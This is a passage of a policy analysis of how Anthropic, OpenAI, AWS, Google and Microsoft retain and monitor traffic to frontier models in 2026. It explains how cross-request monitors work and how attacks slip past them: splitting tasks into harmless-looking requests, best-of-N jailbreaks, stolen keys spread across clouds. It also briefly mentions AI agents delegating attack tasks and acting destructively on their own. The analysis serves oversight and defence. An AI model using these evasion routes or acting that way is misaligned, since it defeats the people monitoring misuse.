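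The firm's suppliers could disrupt that arrangement. Forrester pointed out that any software supplier might enable one of the new models overnight, and the firm's text could then end up in a 30-day log without the firm having any say.

The terms on who could read the data soon changed. A user named lebovic, in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, shared Anthropic's help page as it stood at launch, and by July Anthropic had reworded it:

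| Term | At launch | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a conversation | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or if the customer asks in writing | Through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for potential harm |
| Reviewers' tools | No exporting, copying or downloading | Not mentioned |
| Record of access | A log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify | The same |
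| What stays beyond 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or data the law requires Anthropic to keep | Data that automated systems have flagged, or data the law requires Anthropic to keep |

The later wording commits Anthropic to less, though what its reviewers do may not have changed. The phrase "for example" allows other reasons for reading a conversation, and a flag is easier to trigger than an investigation. The page that lists Covered Models still uses the older test of a safety investigation, so a customer's lawyer would have to ask which test applies.

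On June 12, three days after launch, Anthropic asked Amazon to cut off both models for all users, citing a US government export-control directive, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide by July 1, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 was therefore on sale without interruption for only about two months under the original rule before Anthropic relaxed it.

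### Anthropic's argument and the objections

#### Stronger models can do more harm

Anthropic argues that these models are much more capable than earlier ones and that some of their abilities help attackers as well as defenders. Its argument is weakest on which models qualify, because it publishes no score or other measure that makes a model a Covered Model, and a "step up" from earlier generations is a relative standard. Anthropic kept Fable 5 on the list when it added Fable 5.2 in November.

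Fable 5's safeguards also complicate the claim. According to Forrester, Fable 5 can block requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. If the safeguards work, Fable 5 adds less risk than its ability alone suggests. But they may not stop an attack split into ordinary-looking tasks, as the 2025 espionage campaign was.

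That campaign used earlier Claude models, and Anthropic still offers ZDR on models below the threshold, so mandatory retention leaves the same gap open for older models. This makes sense only if the newer models' extra capability makes the same kind of attack considerably worse, which is plausible for hacking but hard to measure from outside the company.

#### Some attacks are visible only across requests

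OpenAI agrees with this part of the argument. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A classifier that saw only one of those tasks might not have flagged it.

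Best-of-N jailbreaking, the example Anthropic put first in June, supports retention less well, since a count of flags would usually expose it.

#### Finding them takes weeks of stored text

Anthropic says it has to retain prompts and outputs temporarily so that its software can analyse them together, although the number or timing of requests is enough to reveal some attacks.

Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days. The activist who used stolen keys to attack political parties continued for a month, so 30 days of data would have just about covered that campaign, but a patient spy could easily take longer. Anthropic may have chosen 30 days for convenience, because that was already its usual limit for API data.

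Forrester noted that the 30-day figure also matches the one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, and suggested that safety monitoring and potential government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". The match is weak evidence of a connection, particularly because OpenAI's 30-day retention of API data dates from 2023.

#### Anthropic has to hold the text, even for trusted customers

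A bank whose employees log in under their own names could reasonably ask why Anthropic needs to monitor its use. Anthropic's best answer is that a thief may be using the bank's credentials. Anthropic made this point on September 1, but not on its June help page. On September 1 it also warned about agents that take destructive actions on their own.

Both dangers are good reasons to monitor trusted customers, but neither requires the text to be stored on Anthropic's servers. Software could read it in a storage account that belongs to the customer. One clear advantage of storing it at Anthropic is that the company's own investigators can read flagged text and act on it without asking the customer. Anthropic had to decide whether that advantage was worth losing the customers who would not accept storage at Anthropic.

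### From the launch to the reversal

Microsoft was among the first companies to hesitate over the retention terms. It was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied them, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which cites a June 10 Reuters report based on an article in The Verge. Free Press Journal reported that Microsoft blocked Fable 5 from the model menu in its internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Other Claude models stayed on the menu because they ran under ZDR. Microsoft was also offering Fable 5 to its cloud customers during the legal review.

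The ARC Prize Foundation runs reasoning tests for AI models. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private test questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article also reports that many businesses declined to use the model, but gives no number.

Some customers publicly supported the rule. Anthropic's launch page quoted the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. In September, Stripe also endorsed the replacement, under which it would keep the logs in its own cloud environment. Its support for both versions suggests that it values the monitoring, but is little evidence of whether Anthropic had to hold the data.

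In mid-August, Anthropic was still defending retention. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

About a week later, on August 19, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, announced that it would keep offering ZDR on its frontier models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. Without naming Anthropic, it said that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. OpenAI was still testing its alternative with early customers, while Anthropic's retention rule was already in force.

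The next day, a Reuters story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd cited an unnamed person who said Anthropic would still require 30 days of retention but let businesses keep the data on their own cloud infrastructure. The person said the change had been in the works for months and involved more than 100 customers. The Stack reported that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm the plan on X.

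Anthropic officially announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, when it released Fable 5.1. EFS would store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, starting later in the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

### The position in December 2026

Businesses that use one of Anthropic's Covered Models still have their prompts and outputs stored for at least 30 days unless they have a special arrangement. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list on November 9, bringing it to six models. Willing's September headline that Anthropic was dropping the retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 was wrong about Mythos and too broad about Fable.

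The temporary ZDR arrangement has several limits:

- It covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but none of the Mythos models, which have looser safeguards.
- Customers may use it only for their own internal business applications, unless they buy a product whose maker has agreed separate terms with Anthropic.
- Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts the organisations it considers eligible. Others can ask through a form, but Anthropic does not publish the criteria in detail.
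- Anthropic may change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

Restricting access to internal use excludes anonymous members of the public, who would be the hardest users to vet, but someone who steals an employee's key could still use the model.

Anthropic thus sets the default according to the model and decides on exceptions according to the customer's standing, much as it does for ordinary ZDR.

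Anthropic describes the arrangement as a transition to EFS that is available "for a limited time", and gives no end date. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that eligible customers have ZDR through December 31, 2026, after which AWS will retain all their traffic for up to 30 days. It mentions only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so a customer using Fable 5.2 on AWS should ask whether the same date applies.

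Anthropic started rolling out the replacement, EFS, to its first customers on Monday, November 23, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Pogorelec describes the release as a public beta on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with support for Microsoft's cloud to follow. If the temporary arrangement ended everywhere on December 31, customers on Microsoft's cloud might have to accept ordinary retention or stop using the models until EFS reached them.

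### OpenAI's right to withdraw ZDR

OpenAI still reserves the right to replace ZDR with Safety Retention or Private Retention for a particular customer and model, although its August announcement sounded like a firm commitment.

| Arrangement | Who it applies to | What the provider keeps | Can its staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Covered Models | All business customers without an exception | All prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers can, for example after a flag |
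| OpenAI's ZDR | Approved customers | Nothing after answering, with stated exceptions | Only images flagged as possible child abuse material |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | Customers it notifies, to investigate or prevent severe risks | Content that its classifiers flag | Yes |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | Customers it notifies | Encrypted logs | No, unless the law requires it |

OpenAI's approach is less restrictive for most customers, because a bank that gives no cause for concern can keep ZDR even on a very capable model. Safety Retention also stores less than Anthropic's default, since it doesn't retain unflagged content. Even under Private Retention, OpenAI indicates that for its main text endpoint it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, which would be much less than a complete log.

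The drawback of Safety Retention is that OpenAI needs a reason to apply it to someone, and an attacker who splits the work into harmless-looking requests may never raise suspicion. Even if OpenAI becomes suspicious, a log of flagged content would not include those requests. Anthropic collects the evidence by default, before anyone is under suspicion. OpenAI's proposed monitoring system is meant to fill this gap in Safety Retention.

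A notice from OpenAI could also cause practical problems. Some services that work under ZDR, including image generation and embeddings (numerical representations of text used for searching), are not eligible for either retention setting. Customers in Europe can still have their data stored in the region under either setting. In some other places, including Canada, neither setting meets OpenAI's conditions for local storage, so a Canadian company that received a notice might lose the right to store its data there for the affected model, even if it had done nothing wrong. Health companies with the required health-privacy agreement can still process patient data on eligible endpoints under both settings.

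### Two readings of the reversal

Some observers saw the September change as a commercial retreat. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, had predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue". Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes him and calls the original rule an unforced error because rivals had kept ZDR. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* lists the change among several measures to retain customers in a month when many people expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing.

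Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* listed data retention, price and overcautious safeguards as subjects of customer feedback. Anthropic cut the cost of typical workloads by an estimated 25% and reduced interventions by its cybersecurity safeguards by about 60% per session in Claude Code. It changed all three at the same time, so a later rise in sales would not show how much business it had lost because of the retention rule.

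The temporary ZDR is the best evidence that Anthropic weakened a safeguard. In the announcement offering it, Anthropic wrote that "it is not sufficient to run automated analysis on each interaction separately" and then discard the data, but temporary ZDR allows this for ordinary traffic. Eligible customers could use Fable without the stored record for twelve weeks before any of them received EFS, and during that time Anthropic extended the offer to a newer model, Fable 5.2.

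On the more favourable reading, customers' objections led Anthropic to build a better safeguard. A monitoring rule doesn't help if customers avoid it by staying on older models with ZDR or moving to a competitor. If EFS brings those businesses back with monitoring that works across requests, it could cover more traffic than the June rule did. A bank's reviewers may also be better than Anthropic's at recognising that an alarming prompt came from an authorised security test.

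The timing partly supports this reading. Anthropic could hardly have designed a system with three cloud companies and more than 100 customers in the day after OpenAI's announcement. But the claim that the system was "in the works for months" comes from one unnamed person, and only ten weeks had passed since the launch. The work could have begun as a response to the first complaints.

The two readings fit different parts of the change. Temporary ZDR was a concession, because Anthropic gave up something it had just called essential and had no equivalent replacement. EFS might still be an improvement, but Anthropic could have kept the June rule in force until EFS was ready. It presumably judged that too many customers would not wait.

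Anthropic already has some of the evidence that would settle how much the concession cost:

- **What the original rule caught.** Anthropic could publish how many attacks it found in stored Fable traffic that its real-time classifiers had missed. If there were none in two months, suspending storage for vetted customers probably cost little. Several serious cases would make the concession look reckless.
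- **How much traffic temporary ZDR covers.** The share matters, and so does what these customers used before. Moving a bank from an older Claude model with ZDR to Fable with ZDR adds risk, while moving it from full retention also removes a safeguard.
- **How well the replacement detects attacks.** Outside testers could run the same simulated campaigns, including stolen keys and work split between accounts, against storage at Anthropic and storage at the customer, then compare how many each system caught and how quickly.
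- **When the design began.** Dated internal documents could show whether Anthropic was planning customer-held storage before June 9 or started after customers refused the rule.

Outsiders will soon be able to see, without Anthropic's help, whether the temporary arrangement on AWS ends on December 31 and its users move to EFS. If so, the gap in monitoring will have lasted four months. If Anthropic and its cloud partners instead keep extending the arrangement, customers with enough bargaining power will in practice have regained ZDR.

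## Who reviews the traffic when a cloud company hosts another developer's model

Many businesses buy Claude or GPT models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft because they already trust one of these companies with their data. This arrangement splits the information an investigator needs to catch misuse between the model's developer and the cloud company. Anthropic wrote Claude's safeguards and learns about new jailbreaks from its own customers' traffic. But if an insurer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, Amazon knows who holds the account and who pays the bill, and it may have the only stored copy of the prompts.

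A product's name doesn't reliably indicate who reviews the traffic. Amazon and Google each offer two versions of Claude, one that they run and one that Anthropic runs. Anthropic always runs Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models.

| Where a business buys Claude | Who processes the text | Who may read text kept for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's staff |
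| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google's staff, and possibly Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |

### How Amazon became the reviewer

In April 2026, nobody at Amazon or Anthropic was supposed to read what customers sent to Claude on Bedrock. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described its abuse detection as "fully automated". Classifiers labelled content with a type of harm and a confidence level, and AWS used these labels to look for recurring behaviour without storing prompts or outputs. When it found a possible violation, it could email the customer for an explanation and suspend customers who didn't reply.

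Every Bedrock customer therefore had something close to zero data retention without applying for it. Amazon could count an account's flags but had no text to compare. Model developers couldn't read the text either, because Bedrock runs their models in accounts that AWS owns and operates, which the developers can't access.

AWS made an exception for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when they launched on June 9. To use either model, a customer had to turn on the "provider_data_share" setting. AWS warned in its launch post that the customer's data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary". According to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon shared the prompts and outputs with Anthropic to be kept for up to 30 days.

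Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, wrote that "Bedrock's neutrality was the product" and that AWS had now made that neutrality conditional. He also complained that anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing for a whole account with a single command, and that AWS had not yet published instructions for blocking that command when the models launched.

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a Reddit user whose organisation handled health data and had signed the required privacy agreement with AWS, but had none with Anthropic that covered Bedrock.

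AWS and Anthropic also gave different accounts of where the data went. AWS said the data would leave Amazon's boundary, while Anthropic said on its help page that the retained data would stay in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's software and reviewers read the text where Amazon stored it.

The rule had changed again by September 1, when Fable 5.1 came out. AWS now required a mode called "aws_review", in which Amazon keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff may read them. Anthropic still makes human review a condition of access, but Amazon does the review and does not share the text with Anthropic.

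This solves most of the problem for a hospital or bank that has already approved Amazon. Its effect on detecting abuse is harder to judge. Amazon's reviewers can presumably compare a suspicious prompt with the account's billing and login records, which Anthropic would not have. But they may be slower to recognise a jailbreak that Anthropic recently discovered on its own platform.

AWS is inconsistent about when its staff may read customer traffic. Its abuse detection page for the European Sovereign Cloud says that people may review only traffic flagged by classifiers. The November version of AWS's *Data retention* states that Amazon may review data from a model such as Fable 5 "on any request". A customer whose rules allow outsiders to read only flagged material would need AWS to confirm which policy applies.

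### How Amazon's retention modes work

A Bedrock customer sets a retention mode for a whole account or for a single project within it. The setting applies only in one Region, AWS's term for a geographic group of data centres. There are four modes, from least to most permissive:

- **none:** Amazon stores no prompts or outputs.
- **default:** the model's own retention policy applies. Amazon may store data for safety, but the developer does not receive it.
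- **aws_review:** Amazon may also let its staff read the stored data.
- **provider_data_share:** the June setting for sharing data with the developer, which AWS now calls legacy.

A fifth value, "inherit", means a project has no setting of its own. Bedrock then uses the account's mode or, if the account is also set to "inherit", the model's default. Each model has a list of allowed modes, and Bedrock rejects a request if the customer's mode is less permissive than the model requires.

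Suppose the insurer has set its account to "none" and its claims project to "inherit". The project then takes the account's mode, "none". Claude Opus 4.8 allows "none", so a request to that model goes through and Amazon stores nothing. Fable 5.2 allows only "aws_review" and "provider_data_share", so Bedrock returns an error for a request to it.

The insurer could set just the claims project to "aws_review", because a project's setting overrides the account's. It could also apply for ZDR on Fable 5.2. If AWS approves, "none" becomes an allowed mode for Fable 5.2 on that account, and the original request works without any change to the insurer's settings.

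| Project | Account | ZDR approved for Fable 5.2? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inherit | none | No | Works, nothing stored | Refused |
| aws_review | none | No | Works, nothing stored | Works, stored for up to 30 days |
| inherit | none | Yes | Works, nothing stored | Works, nothing stored |

The middle row shows that a customer's mode only limits what may be stored. Opus 4.8 doesn't require storage, so Amazon keeps none of the model's text, even in a project that would allow it. The insurer can therefore use both models in one project without having everything logged.

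AWS's documentation has not always been clear on this point. In June, AWS promised that nothing would change for older models, but it used Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data Amazon retained and did not list "none" among that model's allowed modes. By October, AWS's *Data retention* listed "none" for Opus 4.8. Customers can run a command that returns a model's allowed modes and the mode in effect.

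Because a project's setting overrides the account's, an employee with permission to change projects could turn on storage for the insurer's claims. AWS provides an organisation-wide policy that blocks every mode except "none". Another allows storage but forbids human review. Fable is unavailable under that policy because its lowest mode includes review by Amazon's staff.

Some customers never changed their June setting, which still works because it is more permissive than "aws_review". It allows Amazon to share their content with developers, though AWS says it does not do so "today". AWS recommends that these customers switch to "aws_review", which would also protect them if Amazon resumed sharing.

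### OpenAI's models on Bedrock and the December deadline

AWS stores less data from OpenAI's models than from Fable. For every OpenAI model except the open-weight gpt-oss family, it keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag. It stores this traffic for up to 30 days, analyses it automatically, and does not share the text with OpenAI. Eligible customers can ask their AWS account team for full ZDR.

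A business that buys directly from OpenAI can avoid most of the standard 30-day log by moving to Bedrock, without having its intended use vetted for an exemption. The drawback, as with OpenAI's Safety Retention, is that a log of flagged traffic misses the parts of an attack that look harmless.

For Fable, Amazon keeps all traffic unless the customer has Anthropic's temporary zero data retention (ZDR). According to AWS's launch post for Fable 5.1, this ZDR ends on December 31, 2026, both on Bedrock and on the Anthropic-run Claude Platform on AWS. By November, AWS also listed Fable 5.2 among the models that require review and offered ZDR to customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), without repeating the end date.

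In October, AWS told customers that Anthropic managed eligibility for zero data retention with Claude and that they should contact their Anthropic representative. In November, it told them to contact their AWS account team or AWS Support instead. AWS still evaluates each account and model "in coordination with the model provider".

AWS does not explain what will happen to an approved customer's settings in January. If it removes "none" from Fable's allowed modes, the result should depend on the mode the customer chose:

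- An account set to "none" would start getting errors. The insurer's software might stop working, but Amazon would not store its text.
- An account set to "aws_review" would keep working, and Amazon would start storing its text. Until then, the approval had prevented storage regardless of the setting.

A customer that wants to avoid accidental storage should therefore use "none" even if its approval makes the other setting harmless for now.

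### Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum

Google requires an extra contract, the Google Cloud *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* (last modified on July 30, 2026), for other companies' most capable models. The addendum overrides the usual logging exemption for customers with a Cloud Master Agreement. The customer instructs Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days. Google may review them with software or, as necessary, through authorised staff with a need to know. It may also combine data for this review, which would allow it to compare requests.

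The customer accepts the addendum separately for each project. An administrator can prevent a team from opting in to logging on its own by withholding the permission needed to accept the addendum.

Google Cloud applies the addendum to these models:

- all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos
- Claude Opus 4.7 and later, and Claude Sonnet 5 and later, but only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program
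- all versions of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna

The entry for the Cyber Verification Program is unusual because it depends on how the customer uses the model. A bank that uses Opus for contracts is not covered by the addendum, while one that enrols for cybersecurity work has everything logged. This targets monitoring more precisely than a rule covering the whole model, but it misses an attacker who uses Opus without enrolling.

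Google also treats OpenAI's models more strictly than Amazon does. If a customer uses GPT Astra on Google Cloud without an opt-out, Google logs every prompt and response, whereas Amazon's rule for OpenAI's proprietary models covers only flagged traffic. OpenAI's policy therefore does not determine how much evidence remains after an attack, and an attacker would leave less with a stolen Amazon Bedrock key than with a stolen Google Cloud key.

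Customers can opt out only if the model's developer allows it. Some developers offer zero data retention for particular models, and Google exempts approved projects from the addendum. Google holds the text and has the contract with the customer, but Anthropic or OpenAI has to approve the exemption. The customer applies through its Google account team, so the developer may be reviewing a request from a company it has never dealt with.

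Google does not encrypt these monitoring logs with customer-managed keys, so customers who manage their own keys get less protection than they might expect. Google does promise 30 days' notice before it adds a generally available feature to the addendum's scope. Farris had criticised AWS for not explaining how customers would learn of such a change.

### Whether Anthropic receives text from Google Cloud

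Google says that Anthropic requires customers who want to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to enable sharing of their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic says that data retained through Google's platform "stays in GCP" (Google Cloud Platform).

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* stated that the technology it supplied to Amazon and Google did not give Anthropic access to customers' content on those platforms. A later version adds an exception for Covered Models, under which customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review data about their use of these models, and that it will process such data from cloud platforms on their behalf.

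The simplest way to reconcile the two statements is to assume that the text stays on Google's servers and Anthropic's software analyses it there, as Farris suggested for Amazon. Google gives this some support by saying that both it and the developers use automated tools to investigate logged data.

Google's statement about sharing may also be out of date. It names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models released in June, even though the addendum covers every version of both. AWS imposed a similar requirement for the same models in June but has since dropped it.

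Neither explanation establishes whether Anthropic's staff can read text that Google holds. Anthropic names Google as the data processor for the Google-managed version, which suggests that Google is in charge of the data but doesn't rule out access by Anthropic. A bank with strict rules on who may see its data would be safer getting a written answer, and assuming until then that Anthropic may have access.

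### Claude in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft runs and monitors OpenAI's models on Azure itself. For Claude, Microsoft tells customers that they agree to Anthropic's terms and that Anthropic processes their data. Microsoft handles the surrounding platform, including logins and billing.

An insurer with Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring for GPT models can't assume that the exemption also covers Claude on the same Azure bill. Microsoft says that zero data retention is available for Claude in Foundry, but this applies to the data Anthropic keeps.

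Customers had trouble finding out how Anthropic handled their data. In April, Meyer (2026) asked on Microsoft's help forum, in *Clarification Need*, what Anthropic retained, for how long and under whose terms. The moderator replied that the documentation did not define this and that customers should not assume Anthropic kept nothing.

Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* now answers part of the question. For some models, customers can choose between two hosting options:

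- **Hosted on Azure:** Anthropic runs the model on Microsoft's infrastructure and stores any retained text there, including flagged text that Anthropic will review. Classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems.
- **Hosted on Anthropic:** the model runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the only option for every version of Fable and Mythos.

A customer can keep its stored text on Azure with Opus 5.5, but not if it moves up to Fable. Anthropic reviews flagged content even when the text is stored on Azure. To use Covered Models, a customer that already has ZDR in Foundry needs a separate Azure subscription with retention turned on.

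Some European buyers object to this arrangement for reasons beyond abuse monitoring. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of where the data is processed and who processes it. A technologist quoted in the same article expected companies to approve OpenAI's models on Azure much more easily because Microsoft operates them.

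Anthropic's role changes again when Microsoft builds Claude into one of its own products. In Azure SRE Agent, a tool for responding to technical failures, Microsoft treats Anthropic as a supplier working under its oversight, and Microsoft's own data protection terms apply. A company could use Claude in both products and have a different data processor in each.

### A campaign spread across several clouds

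Anthropic considers comparison across accounts essential, but such comparison becomes harder when different companies hold the data, because each can compare only the part it has.

Suppose a thief has stolen three keys, one for Bedrock, one for Google-managed Claude and one for Anthropic's own platform, and sends 16 requests through each. As in the earlier invented example, a classifier has a 20% chance of flagging each malicious request. A company investigates an account after six flags.

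Each company then has about an 8% chance of reaching six flags, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 23%. If somebody could add up the flags from all 48 requests, the chance of reaching six would be 94%. That would require knowing that the three accounts belonged to the same attack, and the clues might be in different companies' records.

Anthropic gets different information from each service:

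- **Its own platform and Foundry:** it processes the text itself, and unless the customer has ZDR it can compare suspicious requests from both. In Foundry, Microsoft holds the login records. An AI-generated answer to Meyer, drawing on Microsoft's documentation, adds that Microsoft may share some billing, usage and contact information with Anthropic.
- **Google-managed Claude:** its software may be able to analyse the logged text, but its exact access is unclear.
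- **Bedrock:** it receives none of the text. In April, AWS said it might give developers anonymised classifier results, but the newer page for its European Sovereign Cloud does not mention them.

Anthropic could learn from anonymised results that hacking requests on Bedrock had doubled in a week, but not that one of the accounts responsible belonged to a company whose key was also being misused on Google Cloud. It could use such figures to improve its classifiers but would struggle to investigate a particular attacker with them.

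Each response in Foundry includes two request numbers, one of them from Microsoft's system, so that support teams can find the same request in both Microsoft's and Anthropic's records. Anthropic describes these numbers as a tool for fixing technical problems, but they could also help investigators match a flagged prompt to a Microsoft account. AWS and Google do not describe an equivalent in their public monitoring rules.

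A host can often deal with misuse that stays on its own cloud. Microsoft could replace the stolen Azure keys in 2024 because it held the account records and controlled access to the models. But it could not have searched accounts on Amazon's or Google's clouds for the same thieves.

The companies could help each other detect abuse without sharing customers' prompts. For example, Amazon could tell Anthropic which network addresses had used a stolen key, and Anthropic could send Amazon a description of a new jailbreak so Amazon's software could look for it. Privacy law and customer contracts would still limit what they could share about identifiable people, but a network address used in an attack reveals much less than a month of an insurer's claims.

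They may already do some of this privately. The moderator who answered Meyer noted that agreements between Microsoft and Anthropic may contain unpublished terms. But neither AWS nor Google commits in its published monitoring rules to telling a developer when it confirms misuse of the developer's model, or to telling other hosts when it suspends a customer. The biology platform that Anthropic banned in 2026 kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR, so a ban by one company may only move the customer to another.

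## Monitoring when the customer holds the records

By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a system for finding misuse across many requests while keeping its own staff away from the text. All three systems still need a record of prompts and outputs for software to search. They differ in where that record is stored, who holds the keys to it and what the provider learns when the software finds something.

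OpenAI and Anthropic built their systems for monitoring customer-held records to serve customers who would not accept ordinary data retention on the most capable models. Google's system covers only one model so far.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Private Safety Processing (PSP) comes in two forms. Under "ZDR with PSP", prompts and outputs stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Your data* requires customers to use this storage and to meet further technical and operational requirements set out in a separate guide. OpenAI's software reads the stored text and looks for patterns across related requests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the software then discards the data and keeps only "narrowly defined signals" about any abuse it detected.

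These safety signals are short alerts sent in place of the content that triggered them. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, so its staff might learn that an insurer's account had produced a severe alert about hacking. The insurer gets the full alert and can look up the prompts in its own storage. OpenAI can suspend the account based on the signal, but its staff cannot open the text that triggered it. If the insurer thinks the alert is wrong, it can send OpenAI some of its records.

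In the other form, Private Retention (formerly called Eyes Off), OpenAI holds the text on its own infrastructure. OpenAI can impose this setting on a customer by written notice.

It is unclear who holds the encryption keys. In August, OpenAI described a storage option, still in development, in which the customer would control the keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. The current rules for Private Retention provide for encrypted logs and no human review "unless required by applicable law", but they don't specify who holds the keys. That exception is hard to reconcile with the August plan, because if the insurer alone held the keys, OpenAI's staff could not read the text for a court without the insurer's help. OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of its technical white paper for the details, and a customer who receives a notice should confirm who holds the keys before sending anything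 sensitive.

Private Retention may also leave the detector with less data, because OpenAI may keep only a sample of unflagged requests. If it sampled 5% of them and an attacker split a job into ten harmless-looking requests, the log would contain at least two, the minimum needed to detect a connection, only about 9% of the time. OpenAI has not published its sampling rate, and it may well compare requests before discarding most of them.

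### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic operates the detection software, which analyses a "rolling window" of traffic in which new requests replace the oldest. The software looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody is using stolen or leaked credentials.

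Flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate them, as the banks wanted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months with Anthropic working out who would hold the data and the keys, what data automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at it.

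Anthropic has published less than that list suggests. It says that review by its employees is not "required", which does not rule it out. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are also separate options, so a bank that turned on the storage but overlooked the automated review would presumably still have Anthropic's reviewers reading its flagged text.

Anthropic also doesn't say in its announcement whether it receives a copy of the flags it sends to customers. It easily could, because it runs the detector. Anthropic can cut off any customer's access to Claude, but it has no reason to do so if only the bank learns of a flag.

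EFS is free, but customers pay their cloud company for storage, reads, writes and data egress, which means moving data out of a cloud or sometimes between its regions. The egress charges suggest that, in at least some setups, the text has to leave the customer's account to be analysed, even though the lasting copy stays there.

### Google's logs and "anonymized shingles"

Google Cloud doesn't charge customers for the logs it keeps in their environment when they use Google's own frontier models, and it doesn't encrypt these logs with customer-managed keys. Google therefore controls both the encryption and the software that reads the logs, so keeping them in the customer's environment transfers little control to the customer.

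A Cloud Master Agreement exempts customers from human review, but the standard online terms do not, so a small firm on those terms gets the storage arrangement without the main privacy benefit.

Google's software turns the logged text into "anonymized shingles" and analyses patterns of use. Google does not define the term, but in computer science a shingle is a short run of consecutive words. To compare texts, software cuts each one into overlapping shingles, usually converts each shingle into a code, and compares the resulting sets. A common measure of similarity is the number of shingles two texts share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both.

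The prompts "scan the network for open ports" and "scan the network for open services" each contain four shingles, or runs of three consecutive words. They share three shingles and have five distinct ones between them, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

If Google uses shingles in this way, it could recognise a jailbreak resubmitted repeatedly with small changes, or the same attack script running on several accounts, without a person reading either. It would be much worse at connecting a question about a flaw in a company's software with a later one about remote access, because the two are related in meaning but may not have three words in common.

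The codes also don't guarantee anonymity. If Google produces them with a well-known formula, anyone who holds the codes can run a guess, such as a patient's full name, through the same formula and check for a match. Adding a secret value to the formula would stop outsiders from doing this. Google has not explained how it anonymises shingles, how long it keeps them or whether it compares them between customers.

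| | ZDR with PSP (OpenAI) | Private Retention with PSP (OpenAI) | EFS with all options on (Anthropic) | Frontier model logs (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's storage | OpenAI's storage | Customer's cloud account | Customer's Google Cloud environment |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer in the August plan; not stated now | Customer | Google |
| Who runs the detector | OpenAI, in a place it has not specified | OpenAI, in a place it has not specified | Anthropic, in a place it has not specified | Google |
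| What the provider gets | Category and severity | Category and severity | Not stated | Shingles and usage patterns |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer | Customer | Google's software, plus its staff for customers on online terms |
| Who can cut off access | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company | Google |

### What customers could use in December 2026

None of these systems was generally available for a provider's whole range of models.

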